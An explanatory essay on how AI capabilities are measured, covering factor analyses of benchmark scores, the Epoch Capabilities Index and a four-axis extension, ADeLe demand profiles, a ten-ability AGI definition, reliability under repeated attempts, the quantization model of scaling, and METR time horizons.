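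If two leading models have almost the same general capability, the one with more Claudiness will tend to score higher on agent tasks and lower on vision tasks, so neither will lead on both.

### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Earlier studies reported three dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. The paper interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models that had only been pretrained and found that the first three components accounted for about 97% of the variance.

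The second result is close to the later ones, because Ruan and colleagues' first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. That component alone could have served as a one-number summary. The team kept two more because they wanted to predict other scores as precisely as possible, and even a small component can help with that.

Burnell and colleagues' three factors are also compatible with a general one. Rotating the axes of a three-factor analysis does not change how well it fits, so the same data may give either a general ability and two contrasts or three particular abilities. Burnell and colleagues used a method that lets the factors correlate, and comprehension had a correlation of 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. When psychologists find correlated abilities like these in people, they often add a general factor, *g*,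 that all of the abilities share. The analysis covered only 29 models, and its fit was poor by the usual standards.

The form of the scores also affects how large the main factor appears. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a study of whether tests measure the abilities they are meant to measure, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. In a standard analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then converted the scores so that S-shaped growth became a straight line, and added each model's size (its number of adjustable parameters) as a cause of the factors. Three factors replaced the large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

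Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for model size. But an analysis of the converted scores that left out model size produced almost the same split, into three factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion seems to have broken up the general factor. All three new factors increased with model size, so they still had something in common.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared how well rival structures predicted answers that were not used to fit them. The data were individual answers by more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. In the table, prediction is the chance that a structure gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than an incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.50. The last column measures how badly the structure reproduces the correlations, so lower is better.

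| Structure | Prediction | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| A general factor plus one for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.77 | 0.04 |

The third structure did best overall. The fourth matched the correlations slightly better but was much worse at predicting new answers, which suggests it had fitted noise in the data. So these scores contain a general factor, and each benchmark also measures something of its own, which may be a real skill or just a quirk such as the answer format. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

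Rules for how many components to keep can disagree on the same data. An older rule keeps any component with a variance above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. When Krakauer analysed nine models on six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49, which passes the older rule but fails parallel analysis, because shuffled scores could produce values up to 1.92.

### Release dates and model size

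Most of these studies pool models of different ages, and pooling can create a correlation by itself. Suppose work on coding never helps with medicine, or vice versa, but developers improve both every year. A model's coding and medical scores then share a trend that depends only on its release date, and each score also has its own separate part.

Suppose the trend has a variance of 4 across the models, and each separate part has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The two scores share only the trend, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released on the same day, the trend is constant, so the correlation is zero.

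The size of the illusion depends on the period the data cover. If release dates are evenly spread, halving the period cuts the variance of the trend to a quarter. The table shows what would happen with two and with ten such unrelated skills, assuming that a variance of 4 corresponds to four years.

| Period | Variance of trend | Correlation between two skills | First component of ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
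| Four years | 4 | 0.8 | 82% |
| Two years | 1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.2 | 28% |
| One day | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The first row would look like strong evidence for a general factor, even though no ability in the example affects more than one kind of task. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

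To check whether release dates explain the pattern, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. If release dates were the whole explanation, the share should have fallen to about 40% or less, the range that shuffled scores usually gave. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, so a model above the trend on one benchmark was usually above it on the others.

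This is good evidence that release dates don't fully explain the correlation, but the sample is small and the check doesn't account for model size. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and the small ones are usually worse at most things. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the 19 tasks, the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Neither study removed the effects of both date and size. The correlation could be lower than either figure among large models released at the same time, which are the ones people most want to rank.

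Unlike a later date, more parameters and more computing power can make a model better. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in the same way, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If more computing power improves every ability, it is a common cause of their improvement. In that case, calling the general factor a stand-in for size partly explains the factor but doesn't show that it is an illusion.

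Krakauer also compared models released within short periods, so that differences in release date would have little effect. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released in the following six months. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. This is possible, but each group contained only seven models. Models were also getting closer to the maximum scores on the tests, which weakens correlations because the small differences that remain are partly due to chance.

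After Krakauer removed the general factor, the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Arithmetic alone would produce about this average, though Krakauer interprets it as a trade-off in which progress on one ability comes at the expense of another. The first component was close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, and a model's deviations from its own average must sum to zero. If those deviations have equal variance on all five benchmarks, their average correlation must be −1/4. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. One was between competition mathematics and advanced science questions, and the other was between school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

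### One ability or many

A general factor summarizes correlations, and different causes can produce the same correlations. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls the deep world and the contingent world. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers have the money to work on all of them.

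AI has looked both specialised and general at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

The difference affects what a ranking can predict. In the deep world, a hospital could expect the model with the highest ECI to do well even on medical tasks that nobody had tested. In the contingent world, the index would be a good guide only to the kinds of work developers had already put effort into. Progress would also depend more directly on spending, because developers would have to pay for improvements in each field separately.

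Psychologists have had a similar argument about *g*, and some of their theories lie between the two worlds. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate because they use overlapping sets of small processes. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 on average, and their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. Factor analysis would produce a general factor, although no single process affects every test. Thomson's explanation could easily apply to AI, because nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand instructions and keep track of intermediate results.

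According to the mutualism theory, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, separate abilities become correlated as a child develops because they help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. Similarly, a model that has learned to write code might learn some mathematics more easily because it can check its calculations.

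The evidence from AI so far counts against the strictest version of the deep world, in which developers could only raise or lower one ability. Claudiness would not exist in that world, though Epoch AI considers its existence only slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, since this spending would be less necessary if every improvement spread to everything else. But developers might buy such data and find that the benefits spread to other abilities anyway.

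The effects of training also suggest that models have more than one ability. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models that had been trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). Other differences between the models could be responsible, but a single ability couldn't be both higher and lower in the same models. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that some later training helps on one benchmark and hurts on another.

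One possible test is to give models an unusual task and see whether their general capability predicts the results. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by giving ten models three tests from neuropsychology: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the version of the pattern test that used images. With ten models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that visual reasoning may be a separate ability.

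It is also hard to know what counts as unusual for a model. Developers don't publish their full training data, and psychologists have known these three tests for decades. Epoch AI suspects a further bias, which is that new benchmarks get more attention if the best models do badly on them.

An experiment would be more decisive. A developer could take several copies of one pretrained model and give one of them extra training in coding, another the same amount in medicine, and a third none at all. Testing all three in both fields, and in fields that neither kind of training covered, would show how far an improvement spreads. The four explanations predict different effects of the coding training on medical scores:

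| Explanation | Effect of coding training on medical scores |
|---|---|
| Deep world | They rise, along with scores in every other field |
| Contingent world | They stay the same |
| Overlapping processes | They rise only as far as coding and medicine use the same processes |
| Mutualism | They may change little at first, but later medical training works better |

The result might depend on the stage of training. Pretraining could improve a model broadly even if reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved little except coding. A developer would have to run the experiment separately for each stage, and with models of different sizes, before drawing a conclusion about AI progress in general.

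## Describing systems by several abilities instead of one

A single scale can rank AI models fairly well, but it fails when people are included in the comparison. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the average person scores 77% and graduates in science and engineering score 98%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people with doctoral training in another field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many language models answer most of the science questions but fail puzzles that nearly anyone can solve.

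The ECI can't produce both results, because its single capability number puts any two test-takers in the same order on every benchmark. Fitting both results requires at least two numbers per test-taker.

### Four abilities per system

An extension of the ECI from September 2026 uses four. The researchers who built it also entered nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models, from the average person up to committees of experts. Their model predicts scores roughly like this:

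score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

- θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities.
- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights, one for each ability. All of them are positive.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty, which the weighted abilities must exceed for a score above the midpoint.
- g is the score that guessing would produce, such as 0.25 on a test with four options.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI.

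Here is an invented example with only two abilities. A person has 3 in puzzles and 0 in science, and an AI model has 0 in puzzles and 3 in science. (The zero weights keep the sums simple.)

| Benchmark | Weight on puzzles | Weight on science | Difficulty | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0 | 2 | 73% | 12% |
| Science exam with four options | 0 | 1 | 2 | 34% | 80% |
| Mixed task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 62% |

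The person does better on puzzles, and the AI model does better on science. They tie on the mixed task because the equation adds the abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

In real tasks, strength in one ability doesn't always make up for weakness in another. Someone who can't read a chart will fail a chemistry question about it, however much chemistry they know. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, so the chances of having enough of each are multiplied together. If the person in the example had an 88% chance of having enough puzzle skill for the mixed task and a 27% chance of having enough science, the score would be 24% instead of 62%. But the computation for this version never converged on a solution. A compromise between the two versions converged only under heavy constraints, and it predicted scores less well.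 The researchers therefore kept the additive version, which may overrate systems with one severe weakness.

The researchers computed the axes, then named each one after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. The last column shows where the best AI models stood at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Above the average person, below experts |
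| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (chemistry and biology) | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ (older question sets) | Unknown, because nobody has run the main tests on current models |

The science result is less impressive than it sounds. On the WMDP chemistry questions, people with a doctorate in the field score 43% and the best AI model scores 81%. But every AI model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. These benchmarks test knowledge of facts from across a whole field, and even a specialist knows only part of their field.

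The researchers also extrapolated the trends of the previous year and a half. If those trends continued, the best models would match domain experts on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. On Agentic Capabilities, they would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. The 95% ranges extend several years beyond these dates, and much further for Agentic Capabilities.

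Four axes fit the data much better than one. The researchers estimated the log probability that each version would give to scores not used to fit it, and added these up. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-axis version's, with a standard error of 33, and about 190 higher than a three-axis version's. However, the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles on which they do well, which are the data that a single axis fits worst, so we can't tell from it how much four axes would add in a comparison of AI models alone.

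### How firm the four axes are

The main weakness is a lack of data. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. The average test-taker has about six scores, and the computation has to estimate four abilities from them. With so few scores, many arrangements of abilities and weights fit the data equally well. Several runs of the computation without further assumptions produced two different sets of axes.

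They got a single set only by adding two assumptions. One is that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the last. The data can override this assumption, and the forecasts left out most of the models whose abilities were poorly estimated, but it still slightly biases the results towards finding progress.

The other, stricter assumption is that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four abilities, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. This is reasonable for science questions but less obvious for puzzles, since a doctorate in chemistry may not help someone predict where a ball will land. None of the domain experts in the data had taken any of the three puzzle tests, so the forecast that AI will reach the experts' level in spring 2027 depends heavily on this assumption.

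Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs fitted the scores as well as the other six but placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best AI models were still below the average person on Fluid Intelligence and were about to pass every human group on Agentic Capabilities. So it's unclear from the data whether AI had passed the average person at puzzles by August.

More human results would help, because some of the existing ones come from very few people. The "average human" score on VPCT comes from three volunteers. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the skilled generalist score comes from one computer science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics, and the domain expert score comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

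Newer results suggest that AI models are quickly catching up with people on puzzles. According to figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The average person scores 60%, and a panel of people can together solve nearly all of it.

### Rating the tasks first

The four axes came from the scores, so different scores could have produced different axes. The alternative is to choose the abilities in advance. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences. A written guide explains what each level of each scale means. On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 is what people learn in high school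 and level 5 is what they learn in graduate school.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand at least as much logical reasoning as anything else. They work out how often the model succeeds at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Doing this for each scale gives a capability profile of 18 numbers.

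A profile can explain scores that otherwise look inconsistent. One small reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that typically demand level 2 or less of each. It scored 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. The model did no better on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy half of OlymMATH (61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because GPQA also demands scientific knowledge.

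AI progress also appears to have more than one cause. In the profiles of the study's 15 models, larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering were better at reasoning and social understanding, even when they were small. A developer can therefore raise some abilities much more than others by choosing what to use its computing power for.

### Why the choice of models matters less

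Factor analysis finds abilities only where models differ. In an undated essay, the ADeLe Team points out that if every model of a generation has some ability, or every model lacks it, the ability causes no variation in scores, so no factor will represent it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, provides an example. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, eight models had tried its 2,876 questions three times each, and 461 questions had received no correct answer from any model. Those questions reveal a shared weakness, but they would add nothing to a factor analysis of the eight models because every model failed them.

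The team thinks this is a main reason earlier studies found one, two or three factors. It makes a similar complaint about the ECI, whose numbers can shift when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks. An ADeLe profile depends only on the model's own answers and the ratings of the questions, so testing a fifteenth model doesn't change the other fourteen profiles.

The team goes too far in arguing that nobody can consistently believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged. A general factor leaves part of every score unexplained, and those unexplained parts can make a model's abilities uneven. The two views conflict only if the factors account for everything, which none of the studies found.

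ADeLe also depends on choices, though of a different kind. People picked its 18 scales, drawing on research into human and animal cognition, and a different group might have picked others. One way to judge the scales is to test how well they predict performance. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demand ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured success by the chance that the program gave a higher probability of a correct answer to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

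| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the text, with a fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | About 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On questions from entirely new benchmarks, predictions from the demand ratings still scored 0.75, while the rival method lost much more of its accuracy. A model's average score can't predict which questions the model will get right, because it gives every question the same probability. The demand ratings have only a small advantage on new tasks, but they are a short list of numbers that a person can read. The test supports the 18 demand ratings more directly than the 18 ability numbers, because the program learned from thousands of the model's own answers and did not need the ability profile.

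ADeLe's profiles tend to underrate the strengths of the most uneven systems, which are the ones a profile should describe best. Suppose a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology, and a system has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in biology. The system fails because of the biology, but the failure counts against its mathematics score because mathematics is the larger demand.

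The first version of ADeLe is also out of date. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the study included no Claude models. Few questions go above level 5, so estimates of ability beyond that are extrapolated. All the questions are text, so ADeLe doesn't measure vision, where people and machines differ most.

### A percentage made from ten abilities

ADeLe measures models against tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures them against a well-educated adult. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed such an adult's versatility and skill. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. It gives each ability a maximum of 10 points and sets tasks for it based on the tests that psychologists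 give to people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

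GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on some, so it leads under any positive weights, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. If the three abilities that didn't improve made up half the total instead of 30%, GPT-4 would score 26% and GPT-5 would score 47%, and the lead would shrink from 30 points to 21.

The total hides the most important gap. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store new long-term memories, so neither could learn a colleague's name on Monday and still know it on Friday unless other software kept a record. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, that would mean scoring a system by its lowest ability instead of the sum, and both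 models would score zero.

Whether a sum or a minimum is better depends on how far one ability can make up for another, which was also the open question about the four-axis model. In practice, AI systems often make up for missing long-term memory by rereading long documents, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. But for a task that takes an afternoon, rereading a long document may work as well as having long-term memory. A sum is therefore a reasonable summary for short tasks, and the minimum becomes more relevant as tasks get longer.

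The scale also stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, so it can measure how far a system falls short of that level but not how far it exceeds it. GPT-5 has the full 10 points in mathematics, and a later model that proves new theorems would get the same score.

### Reliability as a further dimension

Every number so far is an average success rate, and two systems with the same average can behave quite differently when they repeat a task. Suppose two models each answer 97% of easy questions correctly. The first always fails the same three questions in a hundred, while the second has a random 3% chance of failing any question. If each question is asked four times, the first model will get 97% of the questions right all four times, and the second will do so for 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first model, but they have to check every answer from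 the second.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on tasks most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. In every family, they succeeded at least once in four attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

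These models evidently could solve the tasks but did not always do so. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points, so models differ far more in reliability than in the ability to get an answer eventually.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these tasks than on text, which is consistent with the human comparisons suggesting that vision is a separate weakness.

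The benchmark doesn't measure how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if a failure would look absurd to a person and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Newer models have had time to improve on such questions, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over six months. Google is asking the public for new questions that current models get wrong.

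Ordinary benchmarks show a similar gap when testers reword the questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared usual accuracy with the share of questions a model answered correctly in every wording and the share it answered correctly in at least one wording. The figures are medians, mostly over about 20 models.

| Benchmark | Right in every wording | Usual accuracy | Right in at least one wording |
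|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |

The typical model could answer three-quarters of the TruthfulQA questions in at least one form, but fewer than one in five regardless of form. A score of 49% therefore understates what the model knows and overstates what a user can rely on.

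Reliability may not fit on a single axis either. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) uses the software engineering definition of reliability, which is the chance that a service will work without failure in future use under stated conditions. Those conditions differ between users, so a school whose pupils type short arithmetic problems and a clinic that uploads photographs of handwritten forms could see very different failure rates from the same model.

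### What more axes cost

Each new axis requires estimating another number for every system and another weight for every benchmark. The four-axis model already needed strong assumptions to make up for missing scores. ADeLe supports 18 scales only because it works with individual questions, but developers and testers often publish only a total score for each benchmark.

Measuring more abilities also leaves more pairs of systems that cannot be ranked, because neither system is better at every ability. If abilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the chance that one of two random systems is better than the other at all *k* abilities is 2/(*k* + 1), which is 40% for four abilities and 11% for eighteen.

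Abilities can also be divided into smaller ones, with no natural place to stop. *A Definition of AGI* counts vision as one of ten abilities, but *HumanSightBench* splits visual perception into many smaller abilities and finds that no model leads on all of them. For example, GPT-6 Astra was behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour, and models with similar total scores could have quite different strengths.

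A user choosing for a particular job often doesn't need an overall ranking. In the invented example with puzzles and science, neither the person nor the AI model dominates the other, but the AI model will do better on any task that depends more on science than on puzzles. An employer who knows roughly what a job demands can therefore use their profiles to choose between the person and the model.

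## Progress in parallel across many tasks and scales

AI systems surpass people at different times on different abilities, as the forecasts from the four-axis model illustrate. More generally, the thesis of parallel progress is that many abilities improve during the same period, each from its own level and at its own rate. If the thesis is true, no single event or score shows how advanced AI is overall. For example, a system's first gold medal in a mathematics contest is a milestone for AI in mathematics, but progress in driving, nursing and legal work has to be assessed separately.

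Two other views compete with this one. Some people think a single general ability improves performance on every task, as in what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world. Others think progress comes in isolated breakthroughs, such as AlphaGo's at Go.

If progress is parallel, a new model that is much better at coding than its predecessor has probably improved at law and planning too, but the size of the coding gain does not reliably predict how large those improvements are.

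Real releases show some progress spreading between fields. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, described a large improvement in controlling robots, even on tasks the model wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots. These results are hard to explain if breakthroughs are isolated.

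Progress is uneven, though, even across software engineering tasks within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for the coding agents that the company's researchers use. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

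### Three kinds of scale

AI also progresses along several scales, meaning quantities that can grow, such as the length of a task. A program repair that takes a professional ten hours is usually harder for an AI system than one that takes ten minutes, because more steps can go wrong.

Another is the amount of training. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 puzzles. The networks learned more of the puzzles as the number of training examples rose from 10,000 to 5 million.

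The last is the number of agents at work. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Running more AI agents can't always make up for each agent being limited to short tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each fix reveals problems that only someone familiar with the earlier work can understand.

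Repeated attempts have limits too. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, one attempt succeeds on about half of all the tasks. Further attempts could raise that to at most about two-thirds, and only if somebody could tell which attempt had worked.

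### How many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

When developers enlarge a language model or give it more training text, its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly, but particular skills often appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain how both can happen.

Their quantization model reconciles the two with three assumptions:

- Knowledge comes in separate skills, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a skill or it hasn't.
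- Some skills are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The share of cases that need skill number *k* is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number. Common skills are very common, and there is a long tail of rare ones.

If each case needs only one skill, the average loss after learning the first *n* skills is approximately:

L(n) = a + c × n^(−α)

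Here *a* is the loss that remains on a case once the network has the skill for it, and *c* is a constant that depends on α and on how much each skill helps. The formula is a power law, so each doubling of *n* cuts the removable part of the loss by the same fraction.

For example, let α be 1, and let the loss on a case be 1 before the network learns the skill for it and 0 afterwards. Skill 1 then covers 61% of cases, skill 2 covers 15%, and skill 12 covers 0.4%. Suppose each skill takes up the same amount of capacity, so that a network twice as large learns twice as many skills.

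| Skills learned | Average loss | Has skill 3? | Has skill 6? | Has skill 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0.24 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 0.13 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The average loss falls steadily, roughly halving at each doubling, while skill 12 shows no progress for four rows and then complete success. Skill 6 also arrives all at once, but it lowers the average by only 0.017, so the change is barely visible there.

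The 500 puzzles tested this idea. In each one, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular digits, which depended on the puzzle, contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly and mostly learned the frequent ones first, while the average loss followed a power law.

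Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual pieces of text across a family of models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. The loss dropped suddenly at one model size for a few pieces, but for most it improved at several sizes. The team suggested that this was because most predictions draw on several skills. That would reconcile the results with the theory, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern.

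Later theories still break learning into many skills, but describe it as less sudden. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually in parallel instead of one at a time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time.

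Taken literally, the quantization model supports a single scale. Every network learns the same skills in the same order, so the number of skills learned, *n*, determines what a network can do. A network with a higher *n* can do everything that one with a lower *n* can, and more. In this model, progress becomes parallel only when developers train on different data.

Suppose coding and medicine each have their own sequence of skills, again with α equal to 1, and a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it. Developer X takes 80% of its examples from coding and 20% from medicine, and developer Y does the reverse.

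| Developer | Training examples | Coding skills | Medical skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 million | 22 | 11 |
| Y | 1 million | 11 | 22 |
| X | 4 million | 44 | 22 |
| Y | 4 million | 22 | 44 |

Quadrupling the number of examples doubles every number in the table. More examples make both developers steadily better at both subjects, but neither ever dominates the other.

### Time horizons in different fields

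Benchmarks have no common unit, so it is hard to check whether abilities improve at different rates. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, an older set of exam questions, but that nobody can easily say how much harder. To address this, METR measures every task by how long it takes a person.

A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve:

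chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance is 50%.
- β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI.

A system with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is about 24 minutes, so a quoted horizon means little without its success rate.

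The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time a system can work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent far less than two hours. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a colleague who knows it well. The standard tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon doesn't apply to every kind of office work.

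METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks. The time horizons it reports are now well out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
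| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Calculated by a separate method | About 20 months |

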